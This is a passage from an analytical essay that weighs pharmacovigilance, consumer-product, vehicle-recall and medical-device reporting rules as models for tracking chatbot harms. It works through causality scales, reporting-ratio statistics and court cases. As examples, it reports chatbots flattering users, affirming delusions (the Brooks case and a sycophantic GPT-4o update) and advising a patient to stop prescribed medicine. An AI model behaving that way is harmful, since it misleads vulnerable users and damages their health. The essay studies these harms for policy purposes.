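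Under the European guideline, the reporting period begins when anyone working for the company, including a contractor, has the four elements, so a support agent who mistakes a report of harm for a question about settings doesn't delay the deadline. Under this rule, Brooks's emails to OpenAI would have started the period. His attempt to report the problem inside ChatGPT might have done so too, because drug companies must regularly check the websites they run for reports of side effects. But applying that duty to private chats would mean scanning everyone's conversations, a much greater intrusion than reading comments on a product page.

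"Unexpected" is harder to apply to chatbots, because it means that the drug's label doesn't list the event, and chatbots have no such label. A developer would have to treat every serious harm as unexpected or else publish a list of known failures. A developer that published a list might be tempted to include everything in vague terms to avoid urgent reports. Drug rules limit this by treating an event as unexpected if it is more severe or more specific than what the label lists. If the label mentions only raised liver enzymes, the death of liver tissue is unexpected. By the same rule, a warning that a chatbot "can make mistakes" would not cover it telling a patient to stop a prescribed medicine.

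Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a report doesn't necessarily mean that the company or the regulator has concluded that the drug caused harm, and the company may deny that it did. Without that protection, lawyers would have good reason to advise companies to report only what they could no longer dispute. With it, the standard for reporting can be very low while the standard for blame stays much higher, though the protection doesn't require a court to ignore the report.

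### Judging one case

An assessor can then consider how likely it is that the drug caused the event. A common tool is the *Naranjo Adverse Drug Reaction Probability Scale*, a ten-question form that Naranjo and colleagues at the University of Toronto published in 1981. An answer of "do not know" always scores zero. In this case, the suspect product is the chatbot, and the event is the woman's illness.

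| Question | Yes | No | In the medicine case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do earlier conclusive reports describe this reaction? | +1 | 0 | Unclear, since earlier reports may concern a different model version |
| Did the event follow the drug? | +2 | −1 | Works well, because the log gives the time of the advice |
| Did the patient improve after stopping the drug or taking an antidote? | +1 | 0 | Closing the app cures nothing, but restarting the tablets might |
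| Did the event return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | Nobody should ask her to stop her tablets twice |
| Could something else alone have caused it? | −1 | +2 | Works, since her original disease may have worsened anyway |
| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | No real equivalent for her illness |
| Did tests find a toxic level of the drug in the body? | +1 | 0 | No equivalent |
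| Did the severity change with the dose? | +1 | 0 | No agreed unit of dose |
| Has the patient reacted this way to a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | Only if she has followed such advice before |
| Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | Works for the illness, through blood tests |

Suppose she restarts her tablets and recovers, and blood tests confirm that she was ill. She scores 2 for timing, 1 for the tests and 1 for recovering, if her tablets are generously counted as an antidote. The rest of her score depends on other possible causes. If her disease could have worsened by itself, her total is 3, or "possible" on the scale. If doctors rule that out, it is 6, or "probable".

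A rating of "definite" requires at least 9 points. Without the questions about taking the drug again, placebo, toxic levels and dose, the highest possible score is 8, so no case could be rated "definite". LiverTox, a US government reference on drugs and liver injury, does allow assessors to award the points for a second exposure even if none took place, provided the causal link is already well known and the test would be unethical. It would be hard to argue that any particular piece of chatbot advice meets those conditions.

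The score's ten questions also don't cover whether the chatbot persuaded the patient to stop taking her tablets. A drug acts on the body directly, while advice harms a patient only if she follows it. Her recovery after restarting the tablets suggests that missing them made her ill, but she might have decided to stop before she asked the chatbot. The earlier messages in the log and anything she told her family that day could help to settle this.

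The scale fits delusions better, because any harm would come directly from the conversation rather than through a prescription or tablet. Brooks's beliefs developed during three weeks of heavy use and began to fade after he consulted Gemini. This resembles a patient improving after stopping a drug, although the second opinion may have helped Brooks more than any break from ChatGPT. Exposing him a second time would still be unethical, and rerunning the model can't replace that test.

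The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, or UMC, in Sweden offers a system based on judgment instead of points. It has six categories, and the same complaint could move through several of them:

- *Unassessable*: nobody can identify the chatbot or add to the daughter's account.
- *Conditional*: the developer is still looking for the log.
- *Possible*: the log contains the advice, but the disease itself explains the illness equally well.
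- *Probable*: the disease is an unlikely explanation, and she recovers after restarting her tablets.
- *Certain*: nothing else can explain the illness, which is a specific, recognized effect of the suspected cause, confirmed by a second exposure if necessary.
- *Unlikely*: the timing makes a link improbable, for example because her symptoms began almost as soon as she read the answer.

UMC expects very few reports to qualify as "certain". Such assessments reduce disagreement between assessors and mark which reports are stronger, but UMC warns that they can't prove a connection, separate valid cases from invalid ones or turn uncertainty into certainty.

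Even that modest benefit varies. In the original test of the Naranjo scale, as summarized by LiverTox, three of the scale's creators assessed 63 cases with a kappa of 0.64 to 0.71. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 meaning none and 1 meaning perfect agreement. When two reviewers later applied the scale to 225 suspected liver injuries in Spain, they agreed on only 45% of them, and kappa fell to 0.17. A scale designed for liver injury reached 0.71 on the same cases. The liver result suggests that a developer or regulator should not simply borrow the Naranjo scale, because questions written for one kind of harm can work poorly for another.

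Reports of harm from chatbots are no easier to judge than reports of drug side effects. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan et al., 2026), pairs of clinically experienced raters read 185 accounts of mental harm that people linked to chatbots. Their agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.52 on whether the person had delusions, 0.44 on whether the chatbot had encouraged harm and 0.35 on whether this was a new mental illness. They agreed perfectly about deaths by suicide. The raters had only brief accounts written after the event, so some of the disagreement probably comes from missing information that a conversation log could supply.

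### Judging many cases

A safety signal is a pattern that suggests a possible causal link and justifies investigation, but doesn't prove the link. According to UMC's *Clinical assessment*, a signal typically takes more than one report, and UMC staff assess a series of similar reports with criteria that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed in 1965. These include how strong and consistent the association is and whether the supposed cause came before the effect.

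When there are too many reports to read, software looks for patterns that deserve attention. The usual method, disproportionality analysis, compares how large a share of one product's reports mention a certain event with the share among all other products. Suppose a database holds 10,000 complaints about chatbots:

| | Reinforced delusions | Other complaints | All complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 (a) | 970 (b) | 1,000 |
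| All other models | 60 (c) | 8,940 (d) | 9,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]. Delusions make up 3% (30/1,000) of the complaints about model A and 0.67% (60/9,000) of the other complaints, so the ratio is 4.5. If model A had no particular connection with delusions, the ratio should be close to 1.

According to slides from the UK regulator, the MHRA, the agency formerly used the PRR, and EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected reactions, uses the reporting odds ratio. That ratio is (a × d)/(b × c), or 4.6 here. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) says the choice of formula matters less than the threshold for investigating. Staff can't investigate all the alarms that a very low threshold produces, but a high one delays or prevents the discovery of real side effects.

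Thresholds usually require a minimum number of reports and a confidence interval whose lower end is above a set value. For model A, the 95% interval runs from about 2.9 to 6.9, so chance is a poor explanation for the ratio. With only three reports of delusions among 100 complaints, the ratio would still be 4.5, but the interval would run from about 1.4 to 14. Its lower end is above 1, so a rule without a minimum number of reports would flag the model over three complaints.

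A ratio of 4.5 means that delusions make up a larger share of complaints about model A than of complaints about the other models. It doesn't show that model A's users are 4.5 times as likely to become deluded, because the table counts only complaints. Suppose model A has 500 million users and the other models have 100 million between them. Model A then has 0.06 reports of delusions per million users and the others have 0.6, ten times as many. In this example, model A has the lower rate because its users file few complaints of any kind.

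The review *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* warns that people misuse such ratios to infer causes, calculate how common a side effect is or rank products by risk, which can cause unjustified alarm. But the European Medicines Agency cites research showing that the ratios correlate with the relative risks found in proper studies of patients. A developer who sees a ratio of 4.5 should therefore investigate, but a newspaper should not use the ratio to rank chatbots by danger.

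### What distorts the counts

The same formula gives very different answers when people's reporting habits change, even if the model's behavior does not.

| What changes | Model A | Other models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 of 1,000 | 60 of 9,000 | 4.5 |
| News about model A prompts 60 more reports of delusions | 90 of 1,060 | 60 of 9,000 | 12.7 |
| Staff find that 15 of model A's 30 reports are duplicates | 15 of 985 | 60 of 9,000 | 2.3 |
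| Model A's developer fixes a billing fault, which ends 500 other complaints | 30 of 500 | 60 of 9,000 | 9.0 |
| News about a rival prompts 540 more reports of delusions | 30 of 1,000 | 600 of 9,540 | 0.5 |
| Nine in ten reporters of every kind stay silent | 3 of 100 | 6 of 900 | 4.5 |

Regulators call reports prompted by news coverage or lawsuits stimulated reports. The European Medicines Agency tells companies to process these the same way as unprompted reports, which is sensible because a person may recognize a real side effect only after reading about it. But an analyst has to check whether a rise in reports followed a change in the product or a story in the press. Publicity can also hide a signal, as the news about the rival shows. The MHRA slides call this masking.

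Duplicate reports are common because a patient and her doctor may report the same event, or one person may write to both the company and the regulator. Similarly, a user, a relative and a lawyer could each submit the same complaint about a chatbot. Two people may describe the same illness differently, so software that looks for matching text can miss the duplicate.

Doctors and patients report only a small fraction of side effects. The last row shows that this doesn't change the ratio if people are equally likely to stay silent about every product and problem, although the smaller numbers make the ratio less certain. Underreporting matters more when it is specific to one product. If only model A gave distressed users false confirmations like the one Brooks received, it would have fewer recorded complaints about delusions, and its ratio would fall.

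People with delusions may also be less likely to report them. Morrin and colleagues compared 95 accounts from users with 90 from relatives, partners and others. Accounts by others were 37.9 percentage points more likely to mention a loss of insight. That may be because users could not recognize their own loss of insight, or because relatives tend to report the most severe cases. Either way, a system that accepted reports only from account holders would miss many of the worst cases.

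### Signals that were right and wrong

Statistical screening can detect real problems early. The European Medicines Agency's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) applied the PRR to old reports to test whether it would have flagged side effects before regulators did. It would have done so in about 54% of cases involving an important side effect, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *EudraVigilance Signal Detection Methods Help Detect Drug Safety Issues Earlier* (2010). The method offered no advantage in the other cases, so the result supports using it alongside ordinary monitoring. The 54% figure does not measure how many flags were false alarms.

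A small number of reports can be enough to suspend a product. By July 1999, less than a year after the US approved the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield, the national database had received 15 reports of intussusception, in which part of a baby's bowel slides into the next part. Health officials recommended suspending the vaccine while they investigated. Later studies confirmed the link, and the manufacturer had withdrawn the vaccine by the end of that year. Suspension was relatively easy to justify because rotavirus rarely kills in the US, so a delay would do little harm.

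Reports of suspected side effects raised a false alarm about statins, which lower cholesterol. US regulators received more reports than expected of ALS, a fatal nerve disease, in people taking statins. They then examined 41 long-term controlled trials and found 9 cases among about 64,000 people on statins, compared with 10 among about 56,000 on placebo. If regulators had withdrawn statins because of the reports alone, patients at risk of heart attacks would have lost a useful treatment.

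In both episodes, regulators used the reports to identify what to investigate, and studies comparing people who had used the product with people who had not showed whether it caused the harm. For chatbots, often only the developer could do such a study.

### What would carry over to chatbots

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposed adverse event reporting for AI, citing the systems for drugs and vaccines as models, and called it a critical first step toward using data to weigh the costs and benefits of regulation. Morrin and colleagues came to a similar view from the clinical side. They could find no surveillance data on the harms they were studying, so they used 237 responses that a support group, the Human Line Project, had collected through its website over six months. After removing duplicates and responses with too little detail, they had 185. They recommend monitoring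 that follows people over time and relates harm to model releases and updates.

The support group's data resemble an early drug-safety database and share its weaknesses. ChatGPT accounted for 68.1% of the cases, which may only reflect its market share. The form for relatives included a question about whether the person had described the AI as conscious, alive or real. This may partly explain why belief in AI consciousness was the most common theme among people with delusions. The form recorded the platform the person had used but not the model version.

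Fewer than half of the accounts gave a date for the reported harm, and most of those that did said it began in the second or third quarter of 2025. OpenAI released its flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025 and, according to Morrin and colleagues, introduced memory across chats the same month. The timing suggests that these changes may have contributed, but growing use could also explain it. So could the survey's timing, since it opened in August 2025 and people may be more likely to report recent events.

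The lack of a version number would be a serious gap in any larger system. A medicine usually stays the same for years, so reports about it can accumulate, while a chatbot may change several times in a few months under the same name. If model A's 30 reports of delusions were spread evenly over six versions, each version would have only five. US drug report forms have a field for the lot number, which can identify a bad batch. A chatbot report would need the model version and the date for the same purpose.

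The drug system's schedule is also too slow for models that change often. The European Medicines Agency notes that studies of signal detection have tested monthly checks, and that more frequent checks are used during intensive vaccination programs. OpenAI began to withdraw the GPT-4o update three days after finishing its release. A monthly check would probably have found the problem only after the update was gone, and even a 15-day report could have arrived too late to prevent any harm. Regulators could still have used such reports to judge whether the withdrawal had worked and to ask what happened to people who had already become unwell.

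Exposure is also harder to measure for models than for drugs. Outsiders can use sales and prescriptions to estimate how many people take a drug, but only a model's developer knows how many people used a given version, or how many of them talked to it about their health. OpenAI publishes its total weekly users, which isn't detailed enough to turn complaints into rates. Developers could report the number of users and long conversations for each version without revealing what anyone wrote. They may regard these figures as commercially sensitive, but they could share them with a regulator in confidence.

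Nobody has settled how to measure a dose of conversation. It could be counted in messages, hours or consecutive days, and Brooks's use would probably be high by any of these measures. In Morrin and colleagues' data, 22.7% of the accounts described intensive use. Even if heavier users suffered more harm, that wouldn't show that the use caused the harm, because a person who is becoming manic may sleep less and chat more. A doctor normally sets the dose of a drug, which makes this confusion of cause and effect less likely.

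Automated screening also needs a shared vocabulary. Drug regulators use a medical dictionary called MedDRA so that reports worded differently can be counted as the same event. Chatbot complaints would need comparable terms for behavior as well as harm, such as "advised stopping treatment" or "affirmed a delusion". The raters' disagreements show that people would need training to apply those terms consistently.

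A high volume of reports can be manageable. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was processing about 6 million reports a year in seven databases. The databases cost about $37 million a year to run, or roughly $6 a report, excluding the companies' work. RAPS reported that on March 11, 2026, the agency launched a single system to replace them, the Adverse Event Monitoring System. The new system publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly. The FDA also plans to use it for consumer complaints and whistleblower reports across all the products it regulates.

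Publishing chatbot complaints in the same way would let outsiders look for patterns, but it would also encourage misleading rankings, since the most popular chatbot would nearly always have the most reports. Opponents could fairly add that people talk to general-purpose chatbots about everything in their lives, so some will fall ill after a chat by coincidence. The same is true of a drug that millions of people take, and regulators handle it by publishing the reports with a warning and investigating before they restrict the product. They can do this because they have the authority to demand more evidence from the company. Laws on AI incidents exist, but if no regulator had that authority, a public database of complaints would produce signals that nobody outside the developer could check.

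Developers can easily run a kind of comparison that a drug company would need months and a large budget to organize. If OpenAI randomly chooses which users try an update before its general release, it has something close to a controlled trial, and it could compare how often signs of delusion appear in chats with the old and new versions.

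## How product-safety regulators treat consumer complaints

In the United States, federal rules for household products, cars and medical devices all require companies to respond to evidence of danger before anyone has fully explained it. The rules apply even though an engineer can take apart a toaster or a truck wheel that has hurt someone and look for the fault, which isn't possible with a medicine the patient has swallowed. They differ in how soon a company must tell the government and in how much the public can read.

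### The duty to report dangerous household products

Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act applies to manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers of household goods. They must immediately inform the Consumer Product Safety Commission when they have information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product breaks a safety rule, has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. A company may have to report a defect that later turns out not to exist, because the duty depends on the information it has at the time.

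In its interpretation of the law, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2019) urges companies to report if in doubt rather than wait for someone to be badly hurt, because they rarely know how likely or serious an injury is when a defect first appears. Companies must evaluate evidence such as customer complaints, lawsuits and test results, but a complaint doesn't automatically require a report.

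"Immediately" means within 24 hours. If it is unclear whether the information is reportable, a company can investigate first, but the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) allows no more than ten days unless the company can justify taking longer. After that, the CPSC assumes the company knows everything a diligent investigation would have revealed. The CPSC (2014) also treats a company as knowing whatever it would have learned by checking its complaints with due care, even if it ignored them. If this rule applied to chatbots, a developer that never opened the log of the woman in the medicine case would soon be treated as knowing what it contained.

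As with drug reports, reporting a problem to the government doesn't establish that the product is dangerous. The Commission's staff decide that case by case. In one of their examples of a defect, a company advertises a garage fan as switching on when carbon monoxide reaches a dangerous level, but the fan doesn't switch on, and nobody knows why. The fan is still defective because people rely on it to remove the fumes. Similarly, if a developer advertised that its chatbot directs people in crisis to professional help, and it often failed to, engineers would not have to explain the failure before calling it a defect.

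In another example, running shoes that can injure long-distance runners are defective because the company markets them for long-distance running. By the same reasoning, a chatbot could be defective if sold as a health adviser but not if sold as a writing aid.

A sharp knife, however, is not defective, because it has to be sharp to be useful. A developer could similarly argue that a chatbot that refused to discuss stopping a medicine would be little help to a patient whose doctor had told her to stop. But the Commission also considers how obvious a danger is and whether a company could foresee misuse. The danger of a wrong answer about tablets is less obvious than that of a sharp knife, because the answer can look exactly like a right one.

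The main weakness of section 15(b) is that the company evaluates the evidence against its own product. Fines are supposed to keep the company honest. Congress set the maximum at $100,000 per violation and $15 million for a related series, according to the Office of Senator Peter Welch's *Consumer Advocacy and Protection (CAP) Act of 2026* (2026), a summary of a bill that five senators introduced. Inflation adjustments raised the limits to $120,000 and $17.15 million in January 2022, according to the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Civil Penalties; Notice of Adjusted Maximum Amounts* (2021).

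These sums may be too small to make companies report. Suppose a company expects a report to lead to a $100 million recall, and sees a one-in-five chance that the Commission would otherwise find out about the problem. The expected fine for staying silent is then at most $3.4 million (0.2 × $17.15 million), far less than the recall. The rest of the incentive to report has to come from the fear of lawsuits and criminal charges.

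### SaferProducts.gov and Company Doe

Consumers can also make a complaint public themselves through SaferProducts.gov, an online database that the Commission opened in 2011, according to Mondaq's *Looking to Litigate in Secret*. Under the U.S. Code's *Publicly available consumer product safety information database*, a report must identify the product and its maker and describe a harm related to the product's use. The reporter must also give contact details and confirm that the information is true, but doesn't have to prove that the product caused the harm.

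The Commission sends the report to the maker before publishing it. The maker can comment or argue that the report is "materially inaccurate", meaning false or misleading in a way that would affect a reasonable consumer's decision about the product. If the Commission agrees, it corrects the report or leaves out the inaccurate material. Otherwise, it publishes the report online within 20 business days of receiving it, along with any comment the maker wants to add. In effect, the maker carries the burden of persuasion, but failing to meet it has fairly minor consequences, because publication establishes only that somebody has complained.

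In *Company Doe v. Public Citizen*, Judge Floyd (2014) describes the first legal challenge to the database. A local government agency had reported the death of an infant and attributed it to a company's product. The company said the report was confusing and contradictory. The Commission proposed several corrected versions, but the two sides could not agree on one. When the Commission prepared to publish, the company sued under the name "Company Doe" and asked the court to keep the case secret.

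The district court heard the whole case under seal. It found that the report was materially inaccurate and did not describe a harm related to the use of the product, and it permanently barred the Commission from publishing it. Three months later, after letting the company propose redactions, the court released its opinion with nearly all the facts and evidence blacked out.

Three consumer groups appealed against the secrecy, and in April 2014 the appeals court ordered the lower court to unseal the entire case. Floyd knew of no case in which a company's bare claim of damage to its reputation had outweighed the public's constitutional right to see court records. Trade secrets might justify sealing part of a record, and courts had also allowed secrecy to protect the privacy of victims and witnesses. Mondaq reports that Company Doe then identified itself as Ergobaby, a maker of baby carriers.

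Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Silverman Comments on Ruling Unsealing Records in Challenge to Public Listing* (2014) points out that the ban on publishing the report remained in force. The firm had represented manufacturers who supported the company. A developer that disputed a complaint about its chatbot could reasonably ask for a similar ban, which would keep a misleading report out of a database without hiding the dispute.

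### Broken wheels and unexplained failures

Car owners can complain to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the complaints without personal details and looks for patterns in them. It can then investigate and order a recall. A manufacturer that concludes on its own that a vehicle has a safety defect must notify the agency within five working days. Large manufacturers also send the agency regular counts of complaints and injury claims, along with the number of vehicles they have built.

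A single letter can start an investigation. In September 1968, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader wrote to the federal auto-safety agency about an accident in which a wheel failed on a General Motors (GM) pickup truck. GM had records of 53 such failures and blamed owners who overloaded their trucks. The agency disagreed, and in 1970 it ordered GM to notify the owners of a defect. GM refused, so the government took it to court.

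The government presented sworn statements from 160 owners about 436 broken wheels. A statistician estimated that if investigators had contacted every owner known to have reported a failure, the total would have been 1,503. GM had fitted about 810,000 of these wheels, so even the higher figure was about one wheel in 540.

In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation*, the government argued that a part that failed in large numbers was defective whatever the cause, and the trial court agreed. GM wanted to count only failures on trucks loaded within its limits. Judge Leventhal (1975) rejected both positions and held that a part is defective if a significant number fail in normal operation, which includes reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes ordinary aging and wear.

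Under this definition, the government must show a significant number of failures, meaning more than a trivial number. The threshold depends on the failure rate, the rate for comparable parts and how important the part is to safety. If the part is supposed to last as long as the vehicle, the government doesn't have to show what caused the failures. The court then presumes that they happened in ordinary use. The burdens of production and persuasion shift to the manufacturer, which loses unless it proves that gross, unforeseeable abuse caused the failures.

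GM still won the appeal, because some of the government's witnesses had carried very heavy loads. One had driven a truck that weighed 9,700 pounds in total, although GM rated trucks with these wheels for at most 6,700. Leventhal sent the case back so that GM could try to prove gross abuse. He added that the government might well win, partly because a metal plate on every truck listed a maximum weight of 7,500 pounds.

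The reasoning matters for language models because engineers often can't trace an answer to a particular fault the way a metallurgist can trace a crack. If courts or regulators applied it to chatbots, a developer could not reject a complaint just because nobody knew why the model gave the answer, and the woman would not have to explain it either. The regulator would need to confirm that a significant number of patients had received similar advice, and the developer could respond that it could not have foreseen how any of them used the chatbot.

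That defense would apply to some users but not others. Leventhal's example of unforeseeable abuse was loading one of these trucks to 12,000 pounds, and an elaborate jailbreak might be comparable. A distressed person who talks to a chatbot for hours every day is more like a truck owner whose overloading GM could foresee. GM's lawyer had admitted that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion", and a GM brochure showed a truck carrying a camper and towing a boat. OpenAI's estimate that 560,000 users a week show signs of a mental health crisis would make it similarly hard to argue that their conversations were unforeseeable.

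A general warning might not help the developer much. In 1969, GM wrote to owners about the danger of overloading. The court held that these letters did not count as notice of a defect because GM blamed certain uses and never acknowledged a problem with the wheels. The usual notice that a chatbot can make mistakes also doesn't acknowledge a specific defect.

### Skidding cars and ambiguous failures

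A later case limits this reasoning. NHTSA claimed that the rear wheels of GM's 1980 "X-cars" locked too early during braking and made the cars spin. By February 1985, the agency was prepared to classify more than 4,000 complaints as probable cases. In *United States v. General Motors Corporation*, Judge Starr (1988) nevertheless upheld a ruling that the government had not proved a defect.

A wheel that breaks in normal use has clearly failed, but any car can skid on ice, on worn tires or when the driver brakes too hard. Drivers could accurately report a skid without being able to tell whether another car would have skidded too. Their complaints were enough to require GM to respond with evidence, but the burden of persuasion stayed with the government.

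GM responded with tests. Together, GM and NHTSA tested 302 X-cars, including some that owners had complained about, and 528 comparable cars. The X-cars braked at least as well as the comparable cars, and no test reproduced the reported incidents. By the 3/p rule, finding no fault in 302 cars rules out only faults that affect more than about 1% of X-cars. But the tests also measured how evenly the brakes worked, so they could have revealed a design weakness even if no car spun.

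Publicity had inflated the number of complaints. In January 1983, NHTSA gave television networks a film clip of an X-car spinning out of control. About 53 million people saw it, and GM and the agency received more reports in the next two weeks than in the previous three and a half years. In a sample of complaints that fit the suspected fault, 91% mentioned the bad publicity. Before the broadcast, there had been only 124 complaints about the 611,651 cars still on the road that GM had not recalled, or about one for every 5,000 cars. Similar models had comparable rates.

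Starr left open the possibility of proving a defect from complaints alone, and he did not require the government to give an engineering explanation. But he allowed the trial judge to consider the lack of one when the other evidence was circumstantial. So the lack of an explanation weakens a complainant's case more when the failures themselves are ambiguous.

Reports about chatbots include both kinds of failure. A chatbot telling a patient to stop a medicine she plainly needs is like a broken wheel. Allan Brooks's delusions are more like a skid, because people also develop delusions without using a chatbot. But X-cars didn't record how hard the driver braked or how slippery the road was, while a log of Brooks's conversations shows what he wrote and how ChatGPT replied. A regulator with the log could assess the chatbot's part in his delusions without relying on Brooks's judgment of what was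 normal.

The X-car case also shows why a recall may not be the right remedy even if a fault exists. The trial judge thought any change to prevent the rear wheels from locking first would make the front wheels lock sooner, which lengthens the stopping distance. Likewise, a model trained never to suggest stopping a medicine might fail to warn a patient about a dangerous allergic reaction.

### Medical-device complaint files

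The rules for medical devices regulate more closely how a company handles each complaint. The FDA requires manufacturers to keep records of complaints and review them to decide whether to investigate. A manufacturer that decides not to investigate must record its reason. Since February 2026, the FDA has imposed this duty through an international quality standard, ISO 13485.

Under a rule like this, OpenAI's staff would have had to investigate Brooks's complaint or record their reason for not doing so. An inspector, or a manager checking a sample of cases, could then have read that reason and noticed the mistake.

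Recording a reason takes much less time than investigating. If a developer received 5,600 serious reports a week, as in the earlier example, and spent ten minutes on each record, the work would take about 930 hours a week, or 23 full-time employees. Staff might paste the same sentence into every file. Inspections can discourage this, but the rule would achieve little without enforcement.

Manufacturers also have to report to the FDA within 30 calendar days of learning of information that reasonably suggests a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The deadline is five working days if the company needs to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. User error counts as a possible contribution, so a company can't skip a report just because the patient misused the device. It doesn't have to report if a doctor or another qualified person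 reasonably concludes that the device was not involved.

A malfunction that hurt nobody can still be reportable if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. A similar rule for chatbots could require a report even in the version of the medicine case where the woman calls her pharmacist and keeps taking her tablets. She would not have to prove harm, but somebody would have to judge how dangerous the same advice could be for another patient.

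### The three systems compared

| | Household products | Cars | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a company's report | Information that reasonably supports a finding of a hazardous defect or serious risk | The company's conclusion that a safety defect exists | Information suggesting that a device may have contributed to death or serious injury, or a malfunction that could if repeated |
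| Deadline | 24 hours, after up to about ten days of investigation if needed | Five working days after reaching that conclusion | 30 calendar days, or five working days in urgent cases |
| Who investigates | The company, then the Commission | The company and NHTSA | The company, with FDA oversight |
| What the public can see | Consumer reports, with the maker's comments | Owner complaints, investigations and recalls | Event reports, without patients' identities |
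| Penalty | Up to $120,000 per violation and $17.15 million for a related series; possible prosecution | Fines that can exceed $100 million for a related series | Fines, seizure of products, court orders or prosecution |

The car system gives a company the most room to delay, because the reporting deadline starts only when the company concludes there is a defect. More than six years passed between Nader's letter and the 1975 decision, which still left the question for a trial. In 1974, Congress let the government order provisional warnings to owners while such a case continues. The household-product rule seems a better model for chatbots, since a developer should not be able to delay a report by putting off its own conclusion.

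### Whether a chatbot is a product

Few general-purpose chatbots fall under these systems today. The U.S. *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972) defines a consumer product as an "article" made or distributed for consumers to use. That word fits a talking toy that contains a chatbot much better than a website. The FDA's authority depends largely on a product's intended use, so an app sold to treat depression may be a medical device, while a general chatbot that gives the same advice usually isn't. Courts decide separately whether a chatbot counts as a product in an injury lawsuit.

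Developers can argue that chatbots differ in substance from manufactured products. GM made 810,000 wheels to the same design, while a chatbot writes a new answer to every message, and that answer depends on what the user tells it. This is a good reason to be careful about calling one bad answer a defect in the whole model. It is a weaker objection to a duty to read complaints and report serious ones, because that duty concerns how the developer handles the information it receives.

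A more practical difficulty is that the product changes. GM built X-cars with several combinations of brake parts, and its records showed that some combinations drew far more complaints than others. In 1981, it recalled 47,371 cars that had one particular valve. A regulator could likewise single out one version of an AI model if it knew which version each complaint concerned.

### Counting failures without knowing the number of uses

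Judging whether a number of failures is significant usually requires knowing roughly how often the product worked. NHTSA knows how many cars a manufacturer has built, but a regulator without an AI developer's usage figures couldn't tell whether 40 confirmed cases of dangerous advice came from 10,000 conversations or 10 million.

The choice of unit also affects how serious the problem looks. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000 conversations about medicines. If the conversations are independent, a patient who has 50 of them a year has about a 0.5% chance of receiving dangerous advice at least once (1 − 0.9999^50). Among a million such patients, about 5,000 would receive it each year. The chance per patient is more than twice the statistician's estimate of the share of GM's wheels that had failed, although most patients who receive the advice might ignore it or check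 it first.

The 1975 decision suggests how to handle missing usage figures. A regulator could begin with confirmed failures and ask whether they were more than trivial, given how badly each could hurt someone. The developer could then produce its usage figures to show that the failure rate was very low or no higher than its competitors'. If it kept those figures secret, it could not rely on that argument.

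A low failure rate would not always excuse the developer. Leventhal noted that failures need not make up a substantial percentage of all the parts produced, and normally would not. An error rate of one in 10,000 might be acceptable when a model gives a museum's opening time, but not when it gives advice that could kill a patient.

### Unverified complaints and reputation

Manufacturers object that a public database can damage a company over an unverified complaint. Law360's *4th Circ. CPSC Ruling Won't Stop Fight For Accurate Reports* (2014) called the Company Doe report inflammatory and argued that it wrongly impugned the company. The X-car case also supports the objection, since the government's own publicity had prompted most of the complaints the government relied on.

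Unlike a company that makes baby carriers, a developer can often check a complaint against its log, but it may not be able to publish what it finds. If the woman had told the chatbot about a rash and her doctor's instructions, the developer could defend the answer only by revealing her medical history. Otherwise, it would have to accept an unfair complaint.

A regulator could avoid this by asking the reporter to let its staff compare her complaint with the log in confidence. The public database entry would then record only whether the two matched, or that the developer no longer had the log. If she refused, the regulator could keep her complaint unpublished and still use it to look for patterns. If the developer did not provide the log within 20 business days, the regulator could publish the complaint with a note that the developer had not responded.

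## Proving defect and causation in court

A regulator can publish a complaint without deciding whether it is true, but a court has to decide before it orders a developer to pay compensation. In most US civil cases, the injured person must show that each part of her case is more likely true than not. When the case is about a harmful chatbot answer, the hardest parts to prove are usually that the behavior was a defect and that it caused her harm.

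### Design defect, failure to warn and negligence

A design defect is a danger in a product's intended design, as opposed to a fault in one badly made item. Liability is strict, so the maker can lose even if it was careful. California courts use two tests. Under the first, which suits products that jurors understand from everyday life, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. The second compares the design's risks with its benefits. Under the 1978 case Barker v. Lull Engineering, once the injured person shows that the design caused her injury, the maker must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. In many other states, she must also show that a safer design was feasible.

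Failure to warn means the maker knew or could have known of a danger and did not warn users adequately. The injured person must also show that a proper warning would have changed what happened. The woman in the medicine case would have to persuade a jury that she would have called her doctor if the chatbot had warned her that it often gives bad advice about stopping treatment.

Negligence concerns the company's conduct instead of the product. The plaintiff has to show that the developer owed her a duty of care and did not act as a reasonable company would have. Earlier complaints from other users are most useful here because they can show what the developer knew. The developer may also dispute that it owed a duty. A woman sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU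 Shooter's Crimes*, the company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn.

### General and specific causation

General causation is whether a kind of behavior can cause a kind of harm, and specific causation is whether it did so in this case. If the woman's medicine controls a disease that worsens without treatment, a textbook may be enough to prove that stopping it can make a patient ill. It is much harder to prove that a chatbot can cause delusions in someone who would not otherwise have developed them.

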